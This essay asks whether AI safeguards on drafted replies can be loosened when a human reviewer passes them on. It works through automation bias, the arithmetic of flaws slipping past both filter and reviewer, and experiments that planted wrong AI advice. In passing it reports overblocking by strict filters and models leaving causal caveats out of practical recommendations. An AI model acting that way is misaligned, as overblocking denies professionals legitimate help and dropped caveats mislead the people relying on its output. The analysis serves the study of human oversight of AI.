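# Should AI safeguards differ when a human passes the output on to the end user?

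## The two routes from an AI model to a customer

Companies, hospitals and public offices use AI language models, programs that generate text in reply to text, in two ways when they deal with the public. The end user is the customer, patient or client who receives the output or is affected by it. On the direct route, output goes straight to the end user, as when a chatbot on a shop's website answers a customer. On the relayed route, it goes first to an intermediary, a worker who sees a draft or suggestion and decides what to pass on.

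Both routes need safeguards, which are measures that keep flawed or harmful output from doing damage. A provider may feel able to relax some of them on the relayed route because a trained person reads everything first, but reviewers often miss errors, so this check may not be enough. Some laws already treat the two routes differently.

Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease writes to her clinic to ask what she can take for a sore knee. The model's answer is 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day, with food. That is ordinary advice for most adults, but it is dangerous for her because ibuprofen can further damage weak kidneys.

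On the direct route, four things could stop this answer from harming the patient. The clinic can bar the model from answering questions about medicines. If it doesn't, a filter (an automatic check that blocks or changes output before any person sees it) could compare the drug with her diagnoses. A warning under the answer, telling people with kidney trouble to ask a pharmacist, might make her pause. Finally, the patient may or may not know that ibuprofen can harm people with bad kidneys. Once she has taken the tablet, a log of the conversation only helps the clinic find out what happened.

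The relayed route can have all of these stops plus a nurse, who reads the draft with the patient's chart open. She probably has the best chance of catching the mistake. But the reply then reaches the patient under her name, perhaps with no warning and no mention of AI, so the patient, who is the last stop, has less reason to doubt it. If the clinic removes the filter because the nurse is there, the relayed route has no more stops than the direct one.

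People can also supervise a direct route. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an AI chatted with customers on its own while a designated worker supervised each chat. An algorithm flagged chats that were going badly, and the worker could take over at any time. But by then the customer had already read whatever the AI had sent. Such a supervisor is not an intermediary, because they can repair the damage from a bad message but cannot hold it back.

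### How three relayed tools work

**A drafted reply in a patient portal.** Patient portals are the websites and apps through which patients write to their clinic. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed a drafting tool built into Epic's record software at a Dutch university hospital. When a message comes in, one model sorts it as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own standing instructions. The software adds the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, current medicines and coming appointments, and a second, stronger model writes the draft. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and chooses to start from the draft or from an empty box. The hospital made review compulsory, so the clinician cannot send the draft immediately.

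Clinicians who kept a fair part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds from their last look at the message to the start of the reply, 74 seconds on the text, and 153 seconds in total. (The medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the total.) Those who chose an empty reply box started sooner, after a median of 34 seconds, and took 157 seconds in total. The draft seems to have shifted time from writing to reading without saving much. No single message has a time limit, but there are many to answer. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite a load of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes a day, more than a third of it outside working hours.

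One of their examples shows a useful edit. A draft advised a patient who had had norovirus to wait until three weeks had passed before sending in a stool sample. The clinician, who could see which test the sample was for, changed this to four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. Slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI, 2025) include a more worrying draft. A patient had no refills left of Percocet, a painkiller that contains the opioid oxycodone. The patient's chart listed an opioid agreement, a contract that sets the terms for receiving such drugs. The draft still read "I will reorder this medication for you" and named the pharmacy, but the clinic sent no reply.

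**A suggested reply in a call-centre chat.** An agent-assist tool is software that suggests replies or next steps to a service worker during a customer contact. Most call centres now use one in some form, according to *What is agent assist?* (Hu and Downie, 2024), a page from the vendor IBM. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies one that Alibaba tried out on Taobao in early 2024. Beside the chat, the worker sees a box with two lines of text, which the customer can't see. The first line gives the customer's likely problem, such as a pending exchange, and the second suggests a step, such as speeding up the exchange. The worker can send a suggestion unchanged with one click, copy it into the chat box and edit it, or ignore it.

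Taobao's workers had little time for each message. They handled an average of 2.68 chats at once. Over a whole chat, the customer waited about 171 seconds in total for nearly twelve messages, or roughly 15 seconds per message, and the worker spent part of that time on other customers. On an average day, workers with the tool sent a suggestion unchanged in about 22 percent of their chats and an edited one in 7 percent. Sending a suggestion unchanged is not necessarily careless, since a routine line about an exchange may need no editing.

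In a commercial product, the suggestion can take up even more of the worker's screen. Zendesk, a large seller of customer-service software, puts it where the worker would otherwise type, according to its guide *Using auto assist to solve tickets*. The worker approves, edits, or dismisses the suggestion, and any reply goes out under the worker's name. After three dismissals in one conversation, the suggestions stop. Some suggestions are macros, which are ready-made replies that can carry attachments. Approving a macro sends its attachments, which the worker cannot preview, so part of the output can reach the customer without anyone having looked at it.

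A programmer who uses AI code suggestions is also an intermediary, but a more distant one, because the end users run the software later and most of them will never see the code. Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* explains that suggestions appear as dimmed text at the cursor while the programmer types. Pressing Tab accepts a suggestion, pressing Escape dismisses it, and continuing to type ignores it. The guide advises running the relevant tests before relying on an accepted suggestion, which gives the programmer a second chance to catch mistakes that a worker in a live chat doesn't get.

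Programmers can look at a suggestion for as long as they like, but in practice they don't take very long. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) observed 55 programming students, who took 12.2 seconds on average to respond to a one-line suggestion. Individual averages ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. Professionals may well be faster. Users of code editors made by the software firm JetBrains accept about 30 percent of the completions they see, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), which also cites earlier research in which developers often accepted a snippet and put off checking it.

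In newer coding tools, an AI agent, a system that carries out a whole task by itself, can change many files before the programmer looks at any of them. If the programmer does nothing, those changes stay in the code, whereas a suggestion that has to be accepted with the Tab key stays out. Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes* describes a setup for GitHub's Copilot in which the edits are already on disk when review begins, and the programmer can keep or undo them one at a time, file by file or all at once. Edits that the agent makes through typed system commands do not appear among the changes to review.

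### What "looser" can mean

A provider can loosen safeguards on the relayed route by relaxing any one of several measures.

| Safeguard | On the direct route | A looser version on the relayed route |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking content | A filter withholds an answer that contains a lethal dose | The pharmacist gets the answer |
| Refusing topics | The chatbot declines every question about medicines | The tool drafts replies about medicines for a nurse |
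| Checking facts | Software withholds an answer that the firm's documents do not support | The worker gets the draft with its sources and does the checking |
| Adding warnings | "Ask your doctor" stands under the answer | No warning, since the reader is the doctor |
| Disclosing AI use | A notice tells the customer that a machine wrote the text | The worker knows and the customer does not |
| Logging | The firm stores every answer | The firm stores only what the worker sent |

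The last row is easy to overlook. A firm that keeps only the sent text loses the drafts its workers corrected, so it cannot find out how often the tool was wrong.

Existing tools mix strict and loose settings. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's suggestions lists filters that block harmful or offensive content, insecure code and, depending on the settings, code that matches public sources before the programmer sees it. GitHub leaves the user to judge whether the code is correct. Zendesk's *About auto assist* describes a confidence score for each suggestion, based partly on whether the text draws on retrieved documents and avoids invented information. Suggestions with low scores stay hidden by default. However, an administrator can tag certain customer requests so that suggestions appear regardless of their score, and a worker can request one manually. Customers do not learn that AI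 is involved, but the software records the replies that workers approve.

Google Cloud's *Smart Reply*, a tool for human agents, is at the strict end because it can only show replies from a fixed list. The tool compiles the list from the company's own past chats, and the company can review and edit it in advance. This is much more restrictive than a chatbot that writes freely to customers, even though a worker stands between the tool and the customer. Filtering therefore isn't a single setting that a provider makes stricter or looser for each route.

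### Three kinds of problem output

Not all bad output is bad in the same way, and the case for loosening may hold for one kind and fail for another.

The ibuprofen answer is a plausible error. It reads well, is right for most people, and contains no wording that would trigger a filter for harmful language. An automatic fact check and a human reviewer do the same job against errors like this, so one could in principle replace the other. Whether a reviewer can replace the fact check depends on how good the reviewer is.

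Other output is true but suits only some readers. A nurse on a poisons helpline needs to know the dose of paracetamol at which liver damage begins, but a chatbot should not give that figure to a teenager in distress. An oncologist may want survival odds stated more bluntly than anyone would state them in a message to the patient. The closest evidence on how models handle such content comes from chatbots on the direct route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, cites a test of three leading chatbots on questions related to suicide. All three reliably refused the high-risk "how-to" questions and answered the very low-risk factual ones. They differed on questions between those extremes, such as the easiest way to buy a firearm in the United States. Knowing who is asking would help a great deal with these questions,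 and on the relayed route the provider often does know.

The intended reader also matters. A note meant only for the oncologist can be blunt, but a draft addressed to the patient needs just one approval to reach them. Business tools have a milder version of this problem. Zendesk lets firms give its assistant internal articles, and warns that its replies may then draw on articles the customer can't access.

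Some content, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, is dangerous in anyone's hands. It is dangerous as soon as the intermediary reads it, even if none of it reaches a customer, because the intermediary, such as a call-centre worker, may misuse it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

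A "flawed suggestion" is AI output that is wrong, incomplete in a way that matters, or unfit for the end user. These flaws can overlap. For example, a toxic dose figure with a misplaced decimal point is wrong, and it is also unfit for the end user, though suitable for the helpline nurse.

### How review fails

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician who reviews AI drafts "the final filter". It adds that this arrangement assumes that people review effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. The best-known reason is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. For example, a benefits clerk might trust the software's "not eligible" over the payslip on her desk.

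Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the nurse sends the ibuprofen draft. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, a patient asks for a refill and mentions chest pain in the last line, the draft deals only with the refill, and the doctor sends it.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one experiment they cite, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Although the task was not customer service, correcting a suggestion also takes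 extra effort in the relayed tools. On Taobao, sending a suggestion takes one click, but correcting it requires typing. Reliability can make the problem worse, and AHRQ warns of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it is seldom wrong and so miss the few errors it makes.

To compare tools and workplaces one needs a number. The relay rate is the share of flawed suggestions shown to intermediaries that they pass on without correcting the flaw:

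relay rate = flawed suggestions passed on uncorrected ÷ flawed suggestions shown

If nurses see 20 flawed drafts in a week and send 7 with the flaw still in them, the relay rate is 35 percent. The acceptance rates that software firms often publish don't measure this, because programmers who accept 30 percent of all completions might be accepting nearly all of the bad ones or hardly any.

To measure how well people catch bad suggestions, a researcher has to know which ones are bad, and the simplest way is to plant them. Hutchison and colleagues planted errors in the code suggested to their students, such as code that counted down where the program had to count up. Students who pressed Tab more often also accepted a larger share of the planted errors, with a strong rank correlation of 0.73. Some of that correlation is to be expected, since a person who accepts nearly everything will accept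 the planted errors too. Average viewing time had a much weaker correlation with the share of planted errors accepted (−0.26), so taking longer over suggestions does not necessarily mean reviewing them more carefully.

Strict filters also overblock, which means they withhold output that would have been correct and useful to the person who asked. For example, a hospice nurse asks for the highest safe dose of morphine, and the tool refuses and gives her a helpline number.

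## Arguments for and against looser filtering, with the arithmetic

The case for looser filtering depends on what the intermediary adds. The nurse in the ibuprofen example has medical training, knows the patient, can change the draft and is responsible for what she sends. A strict filter also hinders her more than it hinders a patient, because she could make good use of some of what it withholds. If so, a filter designed for patients is stricter than a nurse needs.

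All five premises are at least partly true. How much loosening they justify depends mostly on how many flawed drafts the nurse catches, and simple arithmetic gives the limit.

### What the intermediary adds

A nurse who knows that ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys may still not think of it while reading a fluent draft that recommends the drug. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of people working with automated aids and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, which training and instructions did not prevent. Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

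Expertise is a much better argument for looser filtering when the output is correct but unsuitable for a layperson. The nurse on the poisons helpline only has to know what to do with the toxic dose of paracetamol, which is part of her job, and doesn't have to find a mistake in the figure.

Experts also depend on cues that something needs checking, and a draft may not contain any. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four leading models on statistical patterns that did not prove cause and effect. The models' answers included this caveat in 92 to 100 percent of trials when the prompt was for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18 percent when it was for practical recommendations. A short request to reconsider restored the caveat in most cases, so the models could give it but usually left it out of their recommendations. The scenarios concerned companies adopting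 AI, and clinical drafts may differ. Still, workers who use these tools nearly always want something practical, and requests of that kind produced the fewest caveats.

The nurse's knowledge of the case is probably the best of the five premises. A general filter would be unlikely to have caught the mistake about the stool sample that the Dutch clinician corrected. But this knowledge only helps if she has time to use it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention, which is the situation of a Taobao worker with two or three chats open. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, as saying that people who oversee automated decisions are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.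 An employer could give reviewers more time, but it often bought the tool to save time.

A filter can only pass a draft or withhold it, whereas a nurse can delete the ibuprofen, suggest something safer and keep the rest of a helpful message, provided she notices the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any visible failure. They often missed these silent defects while feeling highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or misread evidence of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports something similar for people checking an agent that operates a computer. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An edit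 also doesn't prove that a nurse checked the draft, since she might change only the greeting and leave the dose as it was.

### Responsibility and the nurse's signature

A person who answers for the result has a reason to be careful, which may weaken automation bias. But a firm can hold someone responsible without giving them much control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

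Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A blockage stopped the flow of cooling water, the reactor shut down automatically, and backup pumps started as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer the level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the focus on them hid the role of the control room's designers and of managers who had ignored recurrent clogging in the filters.

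A nurse reviewing drafts could end up in a similar position. If the ibuprofen reply goes out, it will have her name on it, but she did not choose the model, she may not know what the filter checks, and her employer decides how many messages she has to answer in an hour.

Public policy often relies on such reviewers. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The policies then create a false sense of security and shift blame for faulty algorithms to frontline staff. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. By that standard, a clinic would have to measure its nurses' relay rate before using their review to justify a looser filter.

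One reply is that this is an argument against bad working conditions, and that accountability may work well when people have real control. A nurse with enough time, the sources in front of her and the freedom to ignore the draft is in a much better position than the operators at Three Mile Island were. The premise therefore holds only in some workplaces, and a provider selling the same tool to all of them can't easily tell which ones.

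The nurse's signature also gives the patient less reason to doubt the advice. The extra trust is usually justified, since a reviewed message should contain fewer errors. But the patient doesn't know how thoroughly the nurse read the draft, so she may trust a message the nurse skimmed as much as one the nurse wrote. Experiments are needed to test whether end users are more sceptical of advice that comes directly from an AI.

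### What strict filters cost a professional

The last premise is that overblocking can cause harm. When the tool refuses to answer the hospice nurse's question about morphine, she loses time and her patient waits in pain. She may also ask a public chatbot that has neither the patient's chart nor the hospice's safeguards, in which case the strict filter could make her work less safe.

Professionals usually have other sources, though. The hospice has a formulary (its reference list of drugs and doses) and a pharmacist on call, so a refusal often just delays the answer by minutes. Overblocking is mainly an argument against filters that react to a topic or to alarming words. It gives much less reason to relax a check that compares a recommended drug with the patient's diagnoses, because such a check seldom withholds anything the nurse would want to send. If it wrongly blocks a reply, for example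 because of an old diagnosis, she can still write the reply herself.

### The basic comparison

A flaw has to get past the filter and then past the intermediary, so the number that reaches end users is a product:

flaws reaching end users = drafts × flaw rate × share the filter passes × relay rate

The share the filter passes counts only flawed drafts. When output goes directly to the end user, no one reviews it, so the relay rate is effectively 1.

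Suppose a clinic has 10,000 drafts, of which 4 percent, or 400, are flawed. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) The filter stops 90 percent of the flawed drafts and passes the other 40. On the direct route, all 40 reach patients. On the relayed route, nurses catch 12 and pass on 28, a relay rate of 70 percent.

Now the clinic loosens the filter on the relayed route so that it stops only 80 percent of flawed drafts. This doubles the number of flawed drafts that get through, from 40 to 80. The nurses relay 56 of these, more than the 40 that patients would have received from an unsupervised chatbot with the strict filter.

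To find the break-even point, set the two routes equal:

drafts × flaw rate × direct share passed = drafts × flaw rate × relayed share passed × relay rate

The number of drafts and the flaw rate cancel, which leaves:

relayed share passed ÷ direct share passed = 1 ÷ relay rate

With a relay rate of 0.7, the permitted ratio is 1/0.7, so the filter on the relayed route can pass about 1.4 times as many flaws as the direct one before patients are worse off. In the clinic's case, that means stopping at least 86 percent of flawed drafts. At that minimum, the looser filter cancels out the safety the nurses add, and patients receive as many flaws as they would from the chatbot. A clinic that employs nurses to make care safer would presumably set its filter well above the minimum.

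The flaw rate cancels only if it is the same on both routes. Suppose a chatbot answers the clinic's easy questions and nurses handle the difficult ones, for which drafts are flawed twice as often. The permitted ratio for the same number of drafts then halves to about 0.7, so the nurses' tool needs a stricter filter than the chatbot.

Some providers would loosen the filter in another way, by flagging suspicious drafts instead of blocking them. The nurse would see the draft with a warning and decide what to do with it. With blocking, a flaw reaches the patient only if it gets past both the filter and the nurse. Flagging also lets through the flaws that the filter detects, unless the nurse acts on the warning.

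*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in the US food-assistance programme, models such a chain. The AI flags 80 percent of the errors it can detect, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors it flags, so together they fix 64 percent of the detectable errors. When either figure is reduced to 60 percent, only 17 jurisdictions reach the target if staff rely on the AI's flags alone. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises this to 24 or 25.

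If the filter flags 360 of the clinic's 400 flawed drafts and the nurses correct 80 percent of those, 72 still go out flawed. Another 28 come from the 40 that the filter missed, for a total of 100, compared with 28 when the same filter blocks flawed drafts instead of flagging them. Flagging preserves useful material that blocking would destroy, but the nurses would have to act on nearly every flag for the relayed route to match the direct one.

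### Flaws that end users act on

A delivered flaw does harm only if someone acts on it. The patient who gets the ibuprofen advice might check the leaflet in the box and put the tablets back. So the comparison needs one more factor on each side, the share of delivered flaws that end users act on:

permitted ratio = share acted on, direct ÷ (share acted on, relayed × relay rate)

Suppose patients act on 60 percent of flaws that come straight from a chatbot and on 90 percent of those that come from a nurse. Under the strict filter, they act on 24 of the 40 direct flaws and on about 25 of the 28 relayed ones. The nurses have removed 12 flaws, but their signatures have made patients more likely to act on the rest. The permitted ratio is 0.60/(0.70 × 0.90), or about 0.95, so strictly speaking the filter should be slightly tighter on the nurse route than on the direct route.

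| Relay rate | Permitted ratio if end users act equally often on both routes | Permitted ratio if they act on 60% of direct and 90% of relayed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.74 |

With these shares, loosening the filter is justified only if the relay rate is below two thirds. Reviewers who let through only one flaw in five could justify a much looser filter, even if patients trust them a great deal. The dispute is therefore about two quantities, the relay rate and the difference that a human sender makes to the end user. The 60 and 90 percent figures are placeholders for the second quantity. If patients believe a chatbot as readily as a nurse, the middle column applies.

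### Flaws that slip past both

Multiplying the shares can mislead when a clinic measures them separately, because the filter and the nurse may miss the same flaws. Suppose the patient's kidney disease never made it into her chart. The filter compares ibuprofen with the listed diagnoses and finds no conflict, and the nurse finds none either because both checks depend on the same chart.

Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system. But someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days before the accident, which cut off the backup water. No indicator in the control room showed that the valves were closed.

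Even without a common source of information, some flaws are harder to see. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29 percent of the planted errors when the rating was two points off, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. If filters also catch large errors more easily, the human reviewer is left mostly with the hard cases.

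Suppose 300 of the clinic's 400 flawed drafts have obvious flaws and 100 have subtle ones. The filter stops all the obvious flaws and 60 of the subtle ones, or 90 percent overall. The nurses relay 20 percent of obvious flaws and 80 percent of subtle ones. If the clinic tests the nurses on unfiltered drafts, it measures a relay rate of 35 percent (60 obvious and 80 subtle flaws out of 400). At that rate, it expects 14 of the 40 flaws that pass the filter to reach patients, but 32 do because all 40 are subtle.

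The same example shows that a decision to loosen a filter should depend on the relay rate for the additional flaws, not the average relay rate. If the looser filter passes 40 more obvious flaws, the nurses relay 8 of them, and the total rises from 32 to 40, exactly the number that reaches patients on the direct route. If it passes 40 more subtle flaws, the nurses relay 32 of them, and the total rises to 64. A provider could therefore relax a filter against obvious mistakes much more safely than one against plausible errors, although obvious mistakes are also the ones a filter can stop with little overblocking.

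Different checkers can complement each other too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewing systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93, so each found some that others missed. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. Human reviewers may have different weak spots from these AI systems, but the refill request with chest pain in the last line poses a similar problem. If the draft reply leaves out the chest pain, it contains no wrong sentence for a filter or a nurse to find. The nurse has a chance of catching the omission only if she reads the patient's message, preferably before the draft.

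### When errors are rare

A good filter leaves the reviewer few flaws to find. In the clinic, if the filter blocks no correct drafts, the nurses see 9,640 drafts, 40 of them flawed, or about one in 240. This is close to the rate in breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Mammograms, like drafts, stay on the screen until the reader moves on.

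Psychologists have studied such work with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target among other objects. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent or more, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). This meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else. Rarity did make people require more evidence before they reported a target, shifting this criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest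 effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some people and in half for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person's mind had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the low-prevalence group.

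A reviewer may also sensibly stop checking when errors are too rare to justify the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when it is worth checking a short financial brief written by someone else. Checking every line takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so a full check is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5 percent. If a nurse in the clinic needs two minutes to compare a draft with the chart, and one draft in 240 has a flaw, she spends eight hours checking for each flaw she could find. That may be well worth it to catch a dangerous drug, but hardly to catch a wrong parking charge. The check also takes time from a nurse with a full inbox, while most of the benefit goes to the patient.

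It is uncertain how far the search experiments apply to written drafts. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right. A nurse rarely gets such feedback, so the effect on her might be weaker. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even do the opposite and start counting borderline cases as examples of the rare category. Judging whether a draft is acceptable somewhat resembles those tasks.

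A looser filter is unlikely to make reviewers alert enough to offset the extra flaws it lets through. If the filter caught 80 percent of flaws instead of 90, the clinic's nurses would see twice as many, about one in every 120 drafts. To keep the number reaching patients at 28, the relay rate would have to fall by half, from 70 to 35 percent. In the search experiments, misses rose three- or fourfold when targets were rare, but most of those experiments compared having a target in about half the displays with having one in 2 to 5 percent, a difference of ten times or more. Doubling a very low rate of flaws would probably affect misses much less.

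The rarity of errors matters more when measuring the relay rate. Nurses may well have a lower relay rate in a test where every third draft contains a planted error than on an ordinary day. If so, a clinic that uses the test rate in the formula will loosen its filter too far.

### Correct drafts that a reviewer spoils

The arithmetic so far leaves out cases where the nurse makes a correct draft worse. Green points out that people override good algorithmic advice and also follow bad advice, and the operators at Three Mile Island switched off pumps that were working properly.

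Even a low rate of such mistakes matters, because correct drafts far outnumber flawed ones. If the nurses introduce an error into one in 200 of the clinic's 9,600 correct drafts, they add 48 flawed messages while fixing only 12 of the 40 that the filter missed. Patients then receive 76 flawed messages, almost twice as many as on the direct route. The nurses reduce the total only if they introduce errors into fewer than one correct draft in 800. A simple count would understate their value if the errors they introduce are minor and the ones they catch are serious, but a clinic can find this out only by recording both kinds.

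More often, a nurse will discard a good draft and write her own reply. This takes extra time but does the patient no harm. Efforts to make reviewers more vigilant may lead them to discard more good drafts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only one worked, and it also led people to report more targets that were not there.

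Filters have the same trade-off. Suppose the clinic's strict filter also withholds 3 percent of correct drafts and the looser one only 1 percent. The looser filter gives nurses 192 more useful drafts and sends 28 more flaws to patients, or about seven useful drafts for every additional flaw. A clinic could accept this for drafts about opening hours and parking. For drafts about medicines it is a poor trade, because one flaw could damage a patient's kidneys, while a nurse could have written the seven drafts herself in two or three minutes each.

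## Experiments with clinicians who were given wrong AI advice

The clinic's relay rate of 70 percent was invented, but it is close to what one experiment found. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington to each review 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages in a simulation. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the 18 drafts had serious flaws.

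Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One had a typo in a drug's name, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last was about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and gave general remarks about stomach viruses.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed the same four flawed drafts and missed 66.6 percent of them on average. At least 13 physicians missed each flaw. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. The group's relay rate was therefore about two thirds. By the break-even formula, a filter in front of these physicians could pass at most 1.5 times as many flaws as one in front of patients.

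Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each flawed draft unedited. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 failed to fix it properly, so at least four physicians edited each draft and still left the flaw in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly every draft, but the physicians' results are a reason to be cautious about treating the edits that clinics record as evidence that errors were fixed.

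Twenty physicians is a small sample. If 13 of 20 miss a flaw, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 43 to 82 percent, which puts the permitted ratio between 1.2 and 2.3. More physicians would narrow that range, but the estimate would still rest on four flaws, and a different four might have given a very different figure. Strikingly, though, physicians did no better on the two emergencies than on the typo. In both emergencies, the draft left out something the patient's message pointed to, like the chest pain in the refill example.

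Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one flawed reply, at least 14 physicians sent a flawed reply and still considered the drafts safe. A clinic therefore can't rely on its reviewers' own opinions to find out whether they are catching errors. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 good drafts made the physicians less watchful.

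### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues tested whether AI training protects physicians from wrong AI advice, in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning. The group with errors averaged 73.3 percent and the other group 84.9 percent, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

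This gap of 11.6 points understates how much a wrong recommendation hurt, because both groups got sound advice on the other three cases:

average gap = (gap on the three flawed cases + gap on the three sound cases) ÷ 2

If the two groups did equally well on the sound cases, the gap on the flawed ones was twice the average, or about 23 points. With the researchers' statistical adjustment, the average gap is 14 points, which doubles to 28. Only about 70 percent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the bad advice had no effect on the rest, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 40 points for those who did consult it.

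The doubling could produce an overestimate. Physicians who spotted one of the errors may have stopped trusting the good recommendations too and done worse on those cases, which would then account for part of the average gap.

The same method gives a rough figure to compare with Biro's. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1 percent in the group whose advice included errors. To produce that average, the second group must have been wrong in about 38 percent of the flawed cases, well below the two thirds in Biro's study. These physicians may have done better because they had more than twelve minutes per case and had to reach a diagnosis themselves, whereas Biro's participants only had to approve a finished text. But the tasks differ in so many ways that this is a guess.

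The physicians were still susceptible to bad advice after the course. The course may have helped, but the trial could not measure this because it had no untrained group for comparison, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests an extra measure on 72 physicians who had already been trained.

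Clinical experience might protect against wrong advice better than a course does. The best-known experiment on this is the mammogram study mentioned earlier. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

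| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong. When its suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that measured accuracy only under those conditions could not have told which readers would catch a mistake.

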